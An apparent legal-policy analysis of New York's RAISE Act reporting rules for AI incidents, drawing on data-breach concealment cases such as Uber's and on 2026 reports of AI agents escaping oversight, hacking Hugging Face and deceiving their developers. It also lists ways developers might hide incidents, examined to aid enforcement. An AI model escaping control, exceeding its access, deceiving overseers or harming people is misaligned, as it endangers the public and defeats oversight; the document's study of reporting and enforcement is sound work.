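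The EU's rules apply to providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which pose what the AI Act calls systemic risk. Under the voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, the deadline depends on the type of harm. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to someone's health. The code also requires updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

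New York is therefore stricter than the EU code about the first report of a death and more lenient about everything after it. Illinois has also enacted frontier AI legislation that covers incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

Davis Wright Tremaine points out that New York's 72-hour deadline is much shorter than California's 15 days. A developer that owes both reports could file in New York on the third day and spend the remaining twelve days improving its California report. If it learned something important in that time, it would be unwise not to update its New York report too. DIGIT may see both versions anyway if the states share reports.

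### Is 72 hours too short?

The deadline was one of the most contentious points in the negotiations over the Act, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. There is little direct evidence on the dispute because SB 53 has been in force for less than a year and New York's reporting duty has not taken effect. The best evidence comes from cyber incidents and from what AI companies voluntarily disclosed in 2026.

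The main objection is that a report on the third day will often be incomplete or wrong. Engineers may not know what a model did, let alone why, and DIGIT could waste time on a mistaken account. In the warehouse example, a 15-day deadline would have expired on 20 January, the date of the amended report, so the first account the state received would have been the better one.

But it would have received that account thirteen days later, and until then it would not have known that an agent had injured someone or that the developer had not yet checked thirty-seven other customers. Twelve more days would also help little with a large investigation. Delta Dental's forensic review took 144 days after the company found evidence of theft, so a 15-day limit would have produced an incomplete report too.

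When Anthropic searched its own transcripts, it missed some of them and so overlooked a fourth case of unauthorised access. A longer deadline does not prevent that kind of error.

OpenAI's handling of the Hugging Face incident is good evidence that an early, incomplete account can be useful. Its investigators connected the company to the incident on 20 July 2026, and it disclosed its part the next day. It had to add important details later, but the first account identified whose models were responsible, which was the most urgent question. Under a 15-day rule, OpenAI could have waited until 4 August.

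That disclosure was voluntary, however, and a company may write differently when the law compels it to report. Its lawyers know that DIGIT can pass the report to the Attorney General, and they may remove every detail that the Act does not require. A short deadline could make this worse, because it leaves less time to decide what the company can safely admit. The good-faith exemption only partly answers this objection, since it protects a company from liability for honest mistakes but not from the consequences of true statements.

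Companies afraid of missing the deadline may also report events that do not qualify, and an office as new as DIGIT could struggle to handle the extra reports. But most reportable incidents involve a death, an injury or a catastrophe, so there should be few of them. Borderline reports of deception are more likely to accumulate, because the definition of deception is vague and does not require harm.

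New York already expects much smaller organisations to report as quickly. Since July 2025, school districts have had to report a cybersecurity incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it occurred (New York State School Boards Association, *New state reporting requirements on cybersecurity incidents in effect*, 2025). A company with $500 million in revenue can hardly argue that it lacks the staff to do what a rural school district must, although AI incidents may be harder to understand than stolen passwords.

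All four companies in the DFS cases were subject to a 72-hour rule, but DFS still waited months to learn what had happened. A short deadline works only if employees know about it and can recognise a reportable incident.

On balance, 72 hours is reasonable for a confidential report with four items, especially when people may still be in danger. The weaker part of New York's design is that it never requires a second report. A company that fears admitting too much can file the minimum and stop, leaving the state with the incomplete account that critics of the deadline expect. DIGIT could correct this by rule without changing the deadline. It could copy the duty to update from Part 500 and give developers 30 days to explain an incident in full, as DFS already does for ransom payments.

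## Hidden breaches and the Uber settlements

Uber reported a data breach to New York five months late and promised in a settlement to obey section 899-aa. Within a year of signing, it paid hackers to keep quiet about another breach, which it hid until November 2017. The states treated Uber differently for lying about the second breach than for reporting the first one late.

### The 2014 breach

In early 2014 an Uber engineer posted a key to the company's cloud storage on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, without realising that the public could read it. On or about 12 May, someone used the key to open a database containing drivers' names and licence numbers. According to the New York Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the settlement that closed the state's investigation, Uber got its first hint in the autumn, when a competitor's former employee told it that someone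 at the competitor might have one of Uber's security keys.

Uber discovered the breach on 17 September 2014 and notified the drivers and the Attorney General 162 days later, on 26 February 2015. By then the Attorney General, Eric Schneiderman, was investigating "God View", an internal Uber tool that showed staff where riders were. His office had written to Uber about the tool on 20 November, two months after Uber discovered the breach and fourteen weeks before the company reported it to him.

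A settlement in January 2016 ended both investigations. Uber paid $20,000, and Schneiderman attributed the whole sum to the late notice in his announcement, reproduced in Talk of the Sound's *A.G. Schneiderman Announces Settlement with Uber to Enhance Rider Privacy* (2016). His office found that Uber had broken section 899-aa knowingly or recklessly. Uber neither admitted nor denied this finding.

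Uber also agreed to comply with section 899-aa, to notify residents and the Attorney General of future breaches when the section required it, and to train staff in breach notification law. The promise to comply made a future case easier to prove, because under the settlement, evidence that Uber had broken its promise would be prima facie proof that it had broken the law. Such proof is sufficient unless the company rebuts it. Uber would also have to pay the state's costs if a court found that it had broken the agreement.

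### The 2016 breach

In October 2016, hackers got into Uber's private GitHub account. They found cloud storage keys in the code, much as the earlier intruder had, and downloaded the names and licence numbers of about 600,000 drivers. They also took riders' contact details, bringing the total to 57 million people worldwide. In November, the hackers told Uber what they had.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, later described Uber's response in an opinion reproduced in the *Appendix to the Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026). Joe Sullivan, the company's chief security officer, and a group of colleagues tracked down the hackers and pressed them to sign a non-disclosure agreement. The agreement described the hack as research under Uber's bug bounty programme, a scheme that rewards outsiders for finding and reporting security flaws, and did not mention that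 the hackers had downloaded data. Uber paid them $100,000, and they agreed to delete what they had taken. They signed first with pseudonyms, then with their real names after Uber had identified them.

Sullivan told Travis Kalanick, then the chief executive, that the hackers had signed. He did not tell Uber's general counsel, though he told other employees that he had.

Uber had particular reason to fear disclosure because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, was still investigating its 2014 breach. Sullivan had just testified to the FTC about how Uber encrypted data, and his team recognised that news of another breach would "play very badly based on previous assertions". Sullivan then approved new statements to the FTC that Uber's stores of private data were encrypted, although the hackers had just taken unencrypted data.

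In autumn 2017 Dara Khosrowshahi replaced Kalanick. Sullivan told him about the hack but falsely said the hackers had downloaded nothing, and left out how much Uber had paid. Uber's board had hired an outside law firm to examine the security team's activities, and that inquiry uncovered the breach and the failure to disclose it. Khosrowshahi fired Sullivan and announced the breach on 21 November 2017. Sullivan had known since at least 15 November 2016, 371 days earlier, that an intruder had compromised Uber's accounts.

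West (2018), in *Turning the Page on the 2016 Data Breach*, recalls spending his first day as Uber's chief legal officer calling state and federal regulators about the breach. He attributes the decision to disclose it to a new management team, which is fair, but it also means that Uber disclosed the breach only after the people who had hidden it no longer controlled that decision.

### The 2018 settlement

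New York's Attorney General opened an investigation after the announcement, then joined the other states and the District of Columbia in a joint investigation. It ended in September 2018 with a multistate settlement that resolved all their claims. Uber paid $148 million, of which New York received about $5.1 million. The Los Angeles Times' *Uber to pay $148 million in settlement over 2016 data breach* (2018) called the settlement the biggest data-breach payout in history. Barbara Underwood, who had succeeded Schneiderman, said the states had "zero tolerance for those who skirt the law".

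The Superior Court of the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment and Consent Decree* (2018) required Uber, which did not admit liability, to run a written security programme and have an independent expert assess it within a year, and then every two years for ten years. California's Attorney General would receive each assessment and could share it with the other states. Uber also had to restrict the practice behind both breaches, which was leaving readable passwords and keys in code stored on outside platforms.

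Other terms correspond closely to the failures of November 2016:

- A qualified lawyer must decide whether the law requires notice of a breach, and the written decision must reach a senior member of the legal department.
- The head of security must tell the chief executive, the chief legal officer and the board each quarter how many breaches occurred and how Uber resolved them. This includes any payment above $5,000 to an outsider who reported one.
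- Employees must have a hotline for reporting misconduct and ethics concerns, and an executive must regularly brief the board on the allegations.

For two years, Uber also had to send the District a quarterly list of every data security incident that any American law required it to report to a government.

The FTC had provisionally settled with Uber over the earlier breach before it learned of the second. It then withdrew from that agreement and negotiated a stricter one, under which Uber could face civil penalties if it failed to notify the agency of certain future breaches. According to the FTC, Uber must also obtain outside assessments of its privacy programme for 20 years.

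### What made the second case worse

The 2016 breach involved a long delay, a payment for silence, a broken promise to New York and a very large number of victims. The states set one sum for all of this and for their claims about poor security, so the amount for each can't be calculated. But the two cases are unusually easy to compare because they involved the same company, the same kind of driver data and nearly the same mistake with keys.

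New York received about 255 times as much from the second settlement as from the first, although the second delay was only 2.3 times as long. The Ninth Circuit puts the number of drivers affected by the first breach in the tens of thousands, so the second affected at most about 30 times as many. Multiplying the two ratios gives only about 70. Attorneys general do not set penalties this way, but the gap between 70 and 255 suggests that they considered more than the delay and the number of drivers.

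The concealment probably explains part of the gap between the two settlements, but we can't tell how much, because the second also covered riders' data and weak security, and fifty-one attorneys general acting together have more bargaining power than one. At the time, Section 899-aa capped civil penalties at $150,000, so most of New York's share must have had another legal basis, such as the state's law against deceptive business practices.

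A delay of about a year was not enough by itself to lead to a payment in the millions. CoPilot, which blamed an FBI investigation for its late notices, waited slightly longer than Uber and paid New York $130,000.

Uber had made the broken promise to New York, so it should have mattered most there. But the state received only 3.4% of the money, despite having about 6% of the country's population. The District of Columbia did better, with $2.62 million. The D.C. Attorney General's *AG Racine Reaches $148 Million Nationwide Settlement Over Uber Data Breach* puts the number of affected drivers there at more than 7,000, which works out to up to $374 per driver, against a national average of about $247. The states agreed on the division among themselves, and there is no sign that New York was paid extra for the broken promise, though it may have strengthened the state's position in the negotiations.

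The settlement terms are better evidence of what worried the states than the money is. They set detailed rules on who decides about notice, who is told of the decision, and who is told of payments to hackers, but for the deadline they only require Uber to obey the existing notification law. This suggests that the states saw secrecy inside Uber as the main problem to fix.

A lawyers' analysis in the Open Legal Blog Archive (2018) drew the lesson from Uber's case that companies must disclose scrupulously even when they believe they have neutralised the threat. Uber might have argued that nobody needed a warning once the hackers had promised to delete the data. The RAISE Act also leaves no room for that argument. It requires a report once an incident has occurred, whether or not the danger continues, so an AI developer that has already shut down a dangerous model must still report the incident.

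### The prosecution of Joe Sullivan

In October 2022 a federal jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's proceeding and of misprision of a felony, which means concealing a known felony from the authorities. In May 2023 the judge sentenced him to three years' probation, a $50,000 fine and 200 hours of community service.

Sullivan has lost every appeal. The Ninth Circuit upheld both convictions in March 2025 and refused to rehear the case that November. In March 2026 he asked the Supreme Court to hear it, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Joseph Sullivan, Petitioner v. United States* (2026). The U.S. Supreme Court's *Order List* (2026) shows that the Court refused on 29 June. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning remains binding on federal courts in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, although the Supreme Court's refusal does not endorse it.

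Sullivan argued that the non-disclosure agreement had authorised the hackers' access after the fact, so there was no felony to conceal. The court replied that access is authorised or unauthorised at the moment it happens. It added that a truthful attempt to legalise the hack would have mentioned the downloaded data. The judges also worried that if companies could grant permission afterwards, hackers could steal data and demand immunity along with the ransom.

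Sullivan also argued that the jury might have convicted him merely for staying silent when he had no personal duty to inform the FTC. The court did not decide whether silence alone would have been enough. Uber accepted that it had a duty to disclose, and anyone who wilfully causes a company to break such a duty can be guilty even if the duty is not his own. The court had no reasonable doubt that the jury would have convicted him on that basis.

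This second ruling is more worrying for a manager at an AI company. The RAISE Act's reporting duty and civil penalties apply to companies, but if a federal agency is already investigating the developer, a manager who wilfully causes the company to withhold information it must disclose could be prosecuted personally.

Without a federal investigation, the comparison is much weaker. Neither of Sullivan's crimes was late notice under state law. The obstruction charge depended on a pending federal proceeding, and a missing report to DIGIT would not by itself create one. Misprision requires someone to have committed a felony. Stealing model weights may be a felony, but a model that escapes on its own has not committed one because it is not a legal person. A manager who knowingly filed a false report with DIGIT would be at greater risk under state law, since New York makes it a crime to knowingly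 submit a false document to a public office.

### Dunkin' and Zoetop

Uber did not tell the victims of its breach about it for a year. Dunkin' Brands, which franchises the doughnut chain, and Zoetop, the company behind the clothing retailer SHEIN, notified some of their customers, but New York accused both of leaving out the most serious facts.

Hackers broke into Dunkin' customers' online accounts to get the money on their stored value cards, either by guessing passwords or by trying ones stolen from other websites. Data Protection Report's *NYAG proposed settlement for credential stuffing attacks* (2020) says that, according to the state's complaint, the company's app developer gave Dunkin' a list in 2015 of more than 19,000 accounts that attackers had accessed over five days. The state alleged that Dunkin' neither warned those customers nor investigated properly.

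More attacks followed in 2018. Dunkin' contacted customers this time, but the state alleged that it told them only that someone had tried to log in, when the attackers had succeeded. National Law Review's *Dunkin' Brands, Inc. Agrees to Pay $650,000* (2020) puts the number of affected customers at about 300,000.

New York sued Dunkin' in September 2019, alleging violations of section 899-aa, the laws against deceptive practices and false advertising, and the law empowering the Attorney General to act against fraudulent or illegal business conduct (Supreme Court of the State of New York, *Consent Order and Judgment*, 2020). A year later Dunkin' agreed to pay $650,000 in penalties and costs without admitting or denying the allegations. Attorney General Letitia James said that Dunkin' "hid the truth" for years (Dissent, *NY Attorney General James Gets Dunkin' to Fill Holes in Security*, 2020).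 The company also had to notify the affected customers, which was about five years late for those whose accounts attackers had reached in 2015, and to reset their passwords and refund stolen balances.

Zoetop could less plausibly claim a misunderstanding. Attackers stole customers' card details, e-mail addresses and scrambled passwords in 2018, and the company's payment processor told it that someone had "infiltrated" its systems and stolen card data, according to Hunton Privacy Blog's *New York Attorney General Fines E-Commerce Parent Company* (2022). Zoetop nevertheless told customers that it had no evidence of card theft. It also announced that the breach affected 6.42 million people, although the attackers had taken the login details for 39 million SHEIN accounts.

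James announced a $1.9 million penalty in October 2022. The Record's *New York AG's SHEIN Haul* quotes her as saying that Zoetop "tried to cover it up". Her office also found that Zoetop's security was poor, so this penalty, too, was only partly for deception.

A partial account can do more harm than silence. A Dunkin' customer who had heard nothing from the company might still have checked her balance after reading about hacked accounts in the news, while a customer whose letter mentioned only an attempt had a reason not to check.

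### The time limit for suing

A company that hides a breach might hope the state will find out too late to sue. Until 2019, section 899-aa gave the Attorney General two years to sue, counted from either the violation or its discovery, as Justia's *2017 New York Laws* (2017) shows. The section did not specify which date applied or who had to make the discovery.

Uber could not have relied much on that time limit. Under the 2016 settlement, if Uber broke the terms, the time limit on the state's claims over the 2014 breach would be treated as paused from the day of signing. So when the second breach came to light, New York could have argued for reopening its claims over the first.

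Under the 2019 amendment, which Proteus Cyber reproduces, the Attorney General now has three years to sue, starting when the office learns of the violation or when the company sends it notice of the breach, "whichever occurs first". The amendment also bars suits more than six years after the company discovers the breach, unless the company "took steps to hide the breach".

Suppose a retailer discovers a breach on 4 January 2027 and tells nobody, and a former employee informs the Attorney General on 1 June 2034. If the retailer only stayed silent, the outer limit expired on 4 January 2033 and the state is too late. If it paid the hackers to sign a false account, the outer limit does not apply, but the three-year limit still runs from the date the state learned of the breach, so the Attorney General has until 1 June 2037.

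The retailer's silence probably doesn't count as a step to hide the breach. If it did, the six-year limit would protect hardly any companies, because most that need it have never given notice. Uber's agreement with the hackers would clearly count. A public statement that understated the breach, like Zoetop's, probably would too, since it gives officials a reason not to investigate.

The amendment also helps a developer argue that the RAISE Act's 72-hour clock starts only after the developer makes its own determination, though probably not enough to win. New York's lawmakers wrote "whichever occurs first" in section 899-aa but not in section 1422, so a developer could argue that they left it out of section 1422 deliberately.

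The RAISE Act does not appear to set its own time limit for suing, so a court would probably apply New York's general three-year limit for penalties created by statute. That period normally starts at the violation, even if the state doesn't know about it. A developer that hid a January 2027 incident until 2031 could argue that the Attorney General was too late to sue.

The state could respond that the developer committed a new violation each day it failed to report. It could also invoke equitable estoppel, a doctrine that lets a court reject a time-limit defense if the defendant's deception kept the claimant from suing in time. That argument would again depend on what the developer did to hide the incident, since silence alone is often not enough. Lawmakers could remove the uncertainty by copying the rule in section 899-aa.

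### What hiding an AI incident could look like

No AI developer has yet had an incident to hide from DIGIT, so the examples here are hypothetical. Some closely resemble the breach cases, while others depend on details of the RAISE Act that have no equivalent in section 899-aa.

| What the developer does | Closest breach case | Would it avoid the duty to report? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relabels a real incident as a planned test | Uber, 2016 | No, if the label came afterwards |
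| Pays an injured person to keep quiet and does not report | Uber, 2016 | No |
| Reports the incident but leaves out most of the harm | Zoetop and Dunkin' | It has reported, but the report may be unlawful |
| Splits one event into several minor ones | Zoetop, loosely | Possibly, if the event qualifies only by its size |
| Avoids making a written determination | Residential Mortgage Services, loosely | Only if a developer may wait for its own determination |

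The closest parallel to Uber's bug bounty agreement would be relabelling an incident as a test. Because the Act excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, a developer could discover a model's deception in ordinary use and then write a memo describing the episode as a planned test. The Ninth Circuit was interpreting a hacking statute, so its ruling would not bind a New York court, but its reasoning fits because the exclusion depends on what the evaluation was designed to do, which cannot be decided after the fact.

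Paying an injured person may be lawful. If an out-of-control agent breaks a warehouse worker's arm, for example, the developer may compensate him and ask him to keep the terms confidential. Uber got into trouble because it paid hackers instead of giving notice and falsely described the payment. The 2018 settlement still allows it to reward people who find flaws. The developer should therefore report to DIGIT whatever it agrees with the worker, and the agreement should leave him free to talk to the authorities.

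Splitting an event into several incidents works best for avoiding the Act's definition of catastrophe, because the $1 billion damage threshold applies to each incident separately. Suppose one agent, acting without human oversight, attacks six companies and does $200 million of damage to each. Treated as one incident, the attack did $1.2 billion of damage and must be reported, but if the developer records it as six incidents, none of them reaches the threshold.

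The Act does not define a single incident, so some of these decisions will be honest. Six attacks by one agent pursuing one goal look like a single event, while six failures by separate copies of a model over a year may not. Evidence of how staff handled the matter would help tell the difference. If one team managed all six attacks and fixed them with one change to the model, separate files for the lawyers would look like an attempt to stay under the threshold. Zoetop is only a loose precedent because the company understated the size of one breach rather than dividing it.

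A developer can also split the elements of an event across separate files. One file might record that engineers lost control of an agent, and another that a customer complained of an injury, with neither referring to the other. Each file describes something that need not be reported, but together they describe a critical safety incident. This could easily happen by accident in a large company. OpenAI's teams failed to connect related warnings before the attack on Hugging Face, and nothing published suggests that the failure was deliberate. Sullivan, by contrast, falsely told colleagues that the general counsel knew about the hack, which is much stronger evidence of concealment than two teams' failure to communicate.

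Avoiding a written determination is harder to classify. DFS penalised Residential Mortgage Services for not reporting a breach it never properly investigated, but did not accuse it of deliberately staying ignorant. A committee that keeps postponing its meeting could be careless, overworked or dishonest. The 2018 Uber settlement addresses this problem by requiring a lawyer to make a written decision about every data security incident. The same rule would make it harder for a developer to hide an incident, whether accidentally or deliberately.

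Reports to DIGIT are confidential, which should make complete silence less attractive than it was for Uber, which faced public embarrassment as well as the FTC. A developer worried about the Attorney General may prefer to file on time and leave out the worst facts. For example, it could report the first warehouse injury and omit two more it already knows about. The Act's ban on misleading statements might not prohibit this, because it does not cover every subject in a report. The other two injuries might also be separate incidents with their own 72-hour deadlines, in which case the developer would have failed to report them.

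## How a late or missing AI report could be found and proved

Data breaches that companies hide often come to light anyway, because hackers demand payment, stolen records go on sale or customers notice strange charges. An AI incident inside a laboratory may not involve hackers, stolen records or customers, so New York officials may never learn of it unless the developer reports it or an employee speaks up.

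For most reportable incidents, the risk is smaller than that suggests. The parts of the definition covering model weights and loss of control require a death or an injury, and a catastrophe is hard to miss. Someone outside the company will usually have been hurt, though they may not know that a frontier model was the cause. Deception is the exception, because a model can deceive its developer, and so demonstrate a greater risk of catastrophe, without harming anyone outside the company.

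### Routes to the Attorney General

If a report is late, DIGIT already has it and decides whether to pass it on to the Attorney General. The New York State Senate's text of section 1422 suggests that DIGIT weigh the severity of the incident, any continuing risk and the need to coordinate with other agencies. This list is open-ended but doesn't mention lateness, so DIGIT might not pass on a report that arrived three weeks late if the incident was minor.

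If a developer files no report, DIGIT has much less to pass on. It could refer a large developer's quarterly summary of risks from internal use, which would be a good lead if it mentioned an incident DIGIT had not heard of. DFS found the unreported breach at Residential Mortgage Services by examining the company, as it routinely does with lenders it supervises. But section 1422 gives DIGIT no power to inspect a developer, so it cannot count on finding unreported incidents that way.

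Members of the public can also report incidents to DIGIT. The office must review what developers send but only "may" review what the public sends. That is understandable, because many people will probably report chatbots that were rude or wrong, but a serious tip could wait a long time among those reports. Anyone with good evidence should probably send it to the Attorney General as well.

An organisation harmed by a model is likely to be a better witness than a stranger. Hugging Face established that the agents in the July intrusion had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). At first, however, it did not know whose models were responsible. A victim in that position can tell the state what happened and when, but not which developer owed the report. The customer in the warehouse example could name the developer,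 because it hired the agent.

Developers also publish accounts of their own incidents, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026. From January, such an account could be evidence that a developer failed to report on time. If a company describes in June how it lost control of a model that injured someone in February, and DIGIT has no report, the Attorney General can get most of her case from the company's website. A developer that has missed New York's 72-hour deadline therefore has a reason to publish nothing. It has the same reason not to report the incident to California, even if it could still meet that state's 15-day deadline.

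In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, claimed that OpenAI had violated California's AI safety law, SB 53, when it released its model GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI disputed this and said that its safety report for the model had clarified ambiguous language in its own framework. California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In September the group also claimed that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised, including ones for loss of control (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

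Both claims came from comparing a company's published promises with its published documents. Nobody outside government can do the same for incident reports, because the reports are confidential. Confidentiality makes developers more willing to file, but it also makes a missing report harder to spot.

### The alert to AI workers

Employees are probably the state's best remaining source of evidence of deception and anything else that happens entirely inside a company. In September 2026 Attorney General Letitia James urged them to come forward. According to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026), a staff report by Fingerlakes1.com, her alert directs workers to the office's whistleblower portal, where they can complain confidentially and anonymously. The alert applies to anyone with relevant inside knowledge and does not identify a particular company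 or investigation.

The alert covers the RAISE Act, which James's office helped to draft, and also invites information about poor data security. It mentions the office's wider authority over privacy, hacking and fraud, including violations of the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. An engineer can therefore report a worrying event without first working out whether it is a critical safety incident, which is useful because many such events will not qualify.

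The state can also learn from a tip when staff first knew of the incident, which would be hard to learn from a victim. But an anonymous complaint is usually only a start, because the office cannot call an unnamed person as a witness and may have no way to ask follow-up questions. The most helpful tips identify documents that the state can then demand from the company, for example by naming the chat channel where engineers discussed the incident.

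Fear of being fired may still keep employees quiet. Section 740 of New York's Labor Law bars employers from retaliating against workers who disclose what they reasonably believe is a violation of law, though workers generally must try to tell the employer first. Many employees of frontier developers work in California, and it is less certain that the New York law protects them.

The state will probably depend on leads like these. James (2026) writes in *Here’s What My Office Did This Week* that her new ASSET unit is responsible for digital scams and online safety as well as the RAISE Act. From June 2027 it will also enforce protections for children who use chatbots, according to *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026). A new unit with that much to do is unlikely to search for unreported incidents without a reason to suspect one.

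### What the state would have to prove

The New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026) allows a civil penalty when a large frontier developer "fails to report an incident as required" by section 1422. In an ordinary civil case, the Attorney General would have to show that each element of the violation is more likely true than not.

| What the state must prove | Likely evidence | Likely dispute |
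| --- | --- | --- |
| The company is a large frontier developer | Its registration with DIGIT, its accounts and its training records | Which affiliates' revenue counts |
| A critical safety incident occurred | Model logs, medical records, the affected organisation's account | Whether the model caused the harm |
| A trigger occurred at a known time | Internal messages, alerts, committee minutes | Who knew what, and which trigger binds |
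| The developer did not report as required | DIGIT's filing records | Whether a late report counts |

The first item should be easy to prove, since a company that has registered as a large frontier developer can hardly deny being one. The second could be the hardest, because the developer may blame someone else for the harm. In the warehouse example, it might argue that the worker broke his arm because the customer had removed a safety guard. If the missing guard was the only cause, the injury did not result from the loss of control and the developer had nothing to report. If the loss of control also contributed, the developer probably still had to report the incident.

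Section 1422 starts the clock when a developer has grounds for a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred, but the developer must report the incident itself. Suppose a developer has such grounds, files nothing, and then learns that the worker had broken his arm in a fall at home. The belief was reasonable but wrong, so there was no incident, and the state probably could not penalise the developer for failing to report. A developer that stays silent in the hope of such an outcome is still taking a risk, because it does not yet know whether an incident occurred.

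The section does not require the state to prove intent, so a company that forgot the deadline has still violated the Act. Unlike section 899-aa, this section does not limit civil penalties to knowing or reckless violations. The omission looks deliberate, because the Act's good-faith exemption covers only false statements.

The state does not have to prove that the developer meant to miss the deadline. This is less harsh than it sounds, because the state must still prove that the developer had learned enough about the incident for the deadline to start running. Most of the argument in a real case would probably be about what the developer knew.

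### Is a late report a failure to report?

Section 1427 does not mention late reports. A developer that filed on the tenth day could argue that it had reported the incident, and that the section penalises only developers that never report. Lawmakers could have written "fails to report on time". Courts tend to read penalties narrowly. The words "as required by section fourteen hundred twenty-two" might only identify which incidents a developer has to report, and not refer to the deadline.

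The better reading is that a late report can be penalized. Section 1422 requires a report within 72 hours, and a report on the tenth day does not meet that requirement. On the developer's reading, a company could wait a year, until the Attorney General was about to sue, and then escape a penalty by sending DIGIT a four-sentence report. Missing the deadline would then carry no penalty, which is hard to reconcile with the care lawmakers took to define when the 72 hours start.

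New York's past enforcement supports the same conclusion. The Attorney General penalised CoPilot for late notice even though its patients eventually got their letters, and DFS treated Delta Dental's late notice as a violation of Part 500. Those cases involved differently worded laws, so they show how the state is likely to argue rather than how a court would rule. The law firm O'Melveny summarises SB 53's penalties as applying to any "failure to comply with the Act's requirements", which would include reporting late.

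The Attorney General's second argument would be that section 1427 separately penalises a large developer that fails to "transmit a compliant document" the Act requires it to transmit. An incident report is arguably such a document, and a late one is arguably not compliant. The developer would answer that lawmakers wrote a specific rule for incident reports and did not mean the general one to cover them too. That answer is plausible, so the state would do better to rely mainly on the first argument.

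It is also unclear whether the penalty covers the 24-hour warning. Section 1422 requires a developer to "disclose" an imminent danger to an appropriate authority, whereas section 1427 penalises a failure to "report". A court would probably treat the two verbs as equivalent, because it would be strange for the most urgent duty in the section to be the only one without a penalty. DIGIT or the Legislature could clarify this in one sentence.

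### Records that would fix the trigger

To prove that a report was late, the state must show when the developer knew enough for the 72-hour deadline to start running. Companies rarely record when a reasonable person would have believed that an incident had occurred, so investigators would have to work out that time from records that employees made for other purposes.

| Record | What it could establish | Its limits |
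| --- | --- | --- |
| Monitoring alerts, with the time staff opened them | When somebody first saw a warning | An unopened alert is probably not knowledge |
| Engineers' chat messages | What staff thought had happened | Early guesses may have been wrong |
| The log of a shutdown or of revoked access | That staff had recognised a loss of control | Does not prove that they knew of an injury |
| Customer support tickets and phone records | When news of the harm arrived | The person who took the call may not have known that a model was involved |
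| Minutes of an incident committee | The date of a determination | Usually later than the first reasonable belief |
| Notices to insurers, and the date of hiring outside investigators | A date by which the company took the matter seriously | Legal advice itself is normally confidential |
| Reports to other governments | The company's own date of discovery | Other laws may use a different trigger |

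No single record is likely to be enough to prove that a report was late. In the warehouse example, the developer revoked the agent's access at 21:10 on Tuesday 5 January. If the developer later told DIGIT that it had learned of the incident on Thursday, the log of that change would show that somebody had recognised a problem two days earlier, but not that anybody knew about the broken arm. The state would also need the record of the customer's call at 18:00. Together, the two records would show that the company had information about both the loss of control and the injury by Tuesday night, which would make its report due on Friday.

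Several of these records are held outside the developer, which makes them harder for it to lose or alter. The customer has a phone log, the hospital has the time of admission, and the insurer has the e-mail. An investigator who doubted the developer's account would sensibly start with these.

Section 1427 allows the Attorney General to sue but does not mention subpoenas, so she would probably use her office's general powers to investigate illegal business conduct. By the time she investigates, the evidence may be gone, because companies routinely delete old logs and the Act does not expressly require developers to keep records of incidents. A company must preserve evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, and if it destroys that evidence, a New York court may let a jury assume that the evidence would have hurt the company's case. That rule would be little help if the developer deleted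 the logs on its usual schedule before anybody suspected an incident.

### California's suit against OpenAI

No state has yet had to prove in court that an AI incident report was late. The closest case so far is a lawsuit that California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. No court has ruled on his allegations.

Bonta had begun a formal investigation of the attack and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September, according to Xinhua and *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). He sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC 47 days later in San Francisco Superior Court.

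The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. It also alleges other attacks by OpenAI's agents, including on foreign government databases that held sensitive health information.

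The complaint alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents.

That gap is weaker evidence of concealment than it first appears. A loss of control in this sense could be anything from an attack on another company to an agent briefly reaching a forbidden website, and OpenAI may have published the serious ones. SB 53 also did not require developers to report a loss of control that hurt nobody. The number is more useful for checking what OpenAI told the public. If a company says it keeps its experiments under strict control, eighty failures are relevant to that claim whether or not it had to report them.

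Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. The complaint describes its answers to his subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information", plus blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) notes the allegation that OpenAI withheld details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company". However, the count of more than 80 incidents came from OpenAI. Companies often object to subpoenas they consider too broad, and a judge may find some of OpenAI's objections proper.

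*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply, a statement to CNBC. The company said it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It complained that the suit appeared to "single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory had found, and said it would keep working constructively with Bonta's office. A misleading statement would not be excused because other companies have the same problem, but OpenAI may be able to use that fact to argue that its precautions were reasonable by industry standards.

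#### Two accounts of when OpenAI knew

The complaint also shows how hard it can be to date a trigger. It says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. But according to OpenAI's published timeline, an alarm from its own monitoring on 19 July led its investigators to make the connection the next day.

The two accounts may be compatible, since Hugging Face had announced the intrusion on 16 July and OpenAI may have seen the announcement. But under a 72-hour rule, the difference between them could determine whether a report was late. If the attack had been reportable in New York, a report from OpenAI on 21 July would have met a deadline counted from the 20th but missed one counted from the announcement on the 16th, which would have fallen on the 19th.

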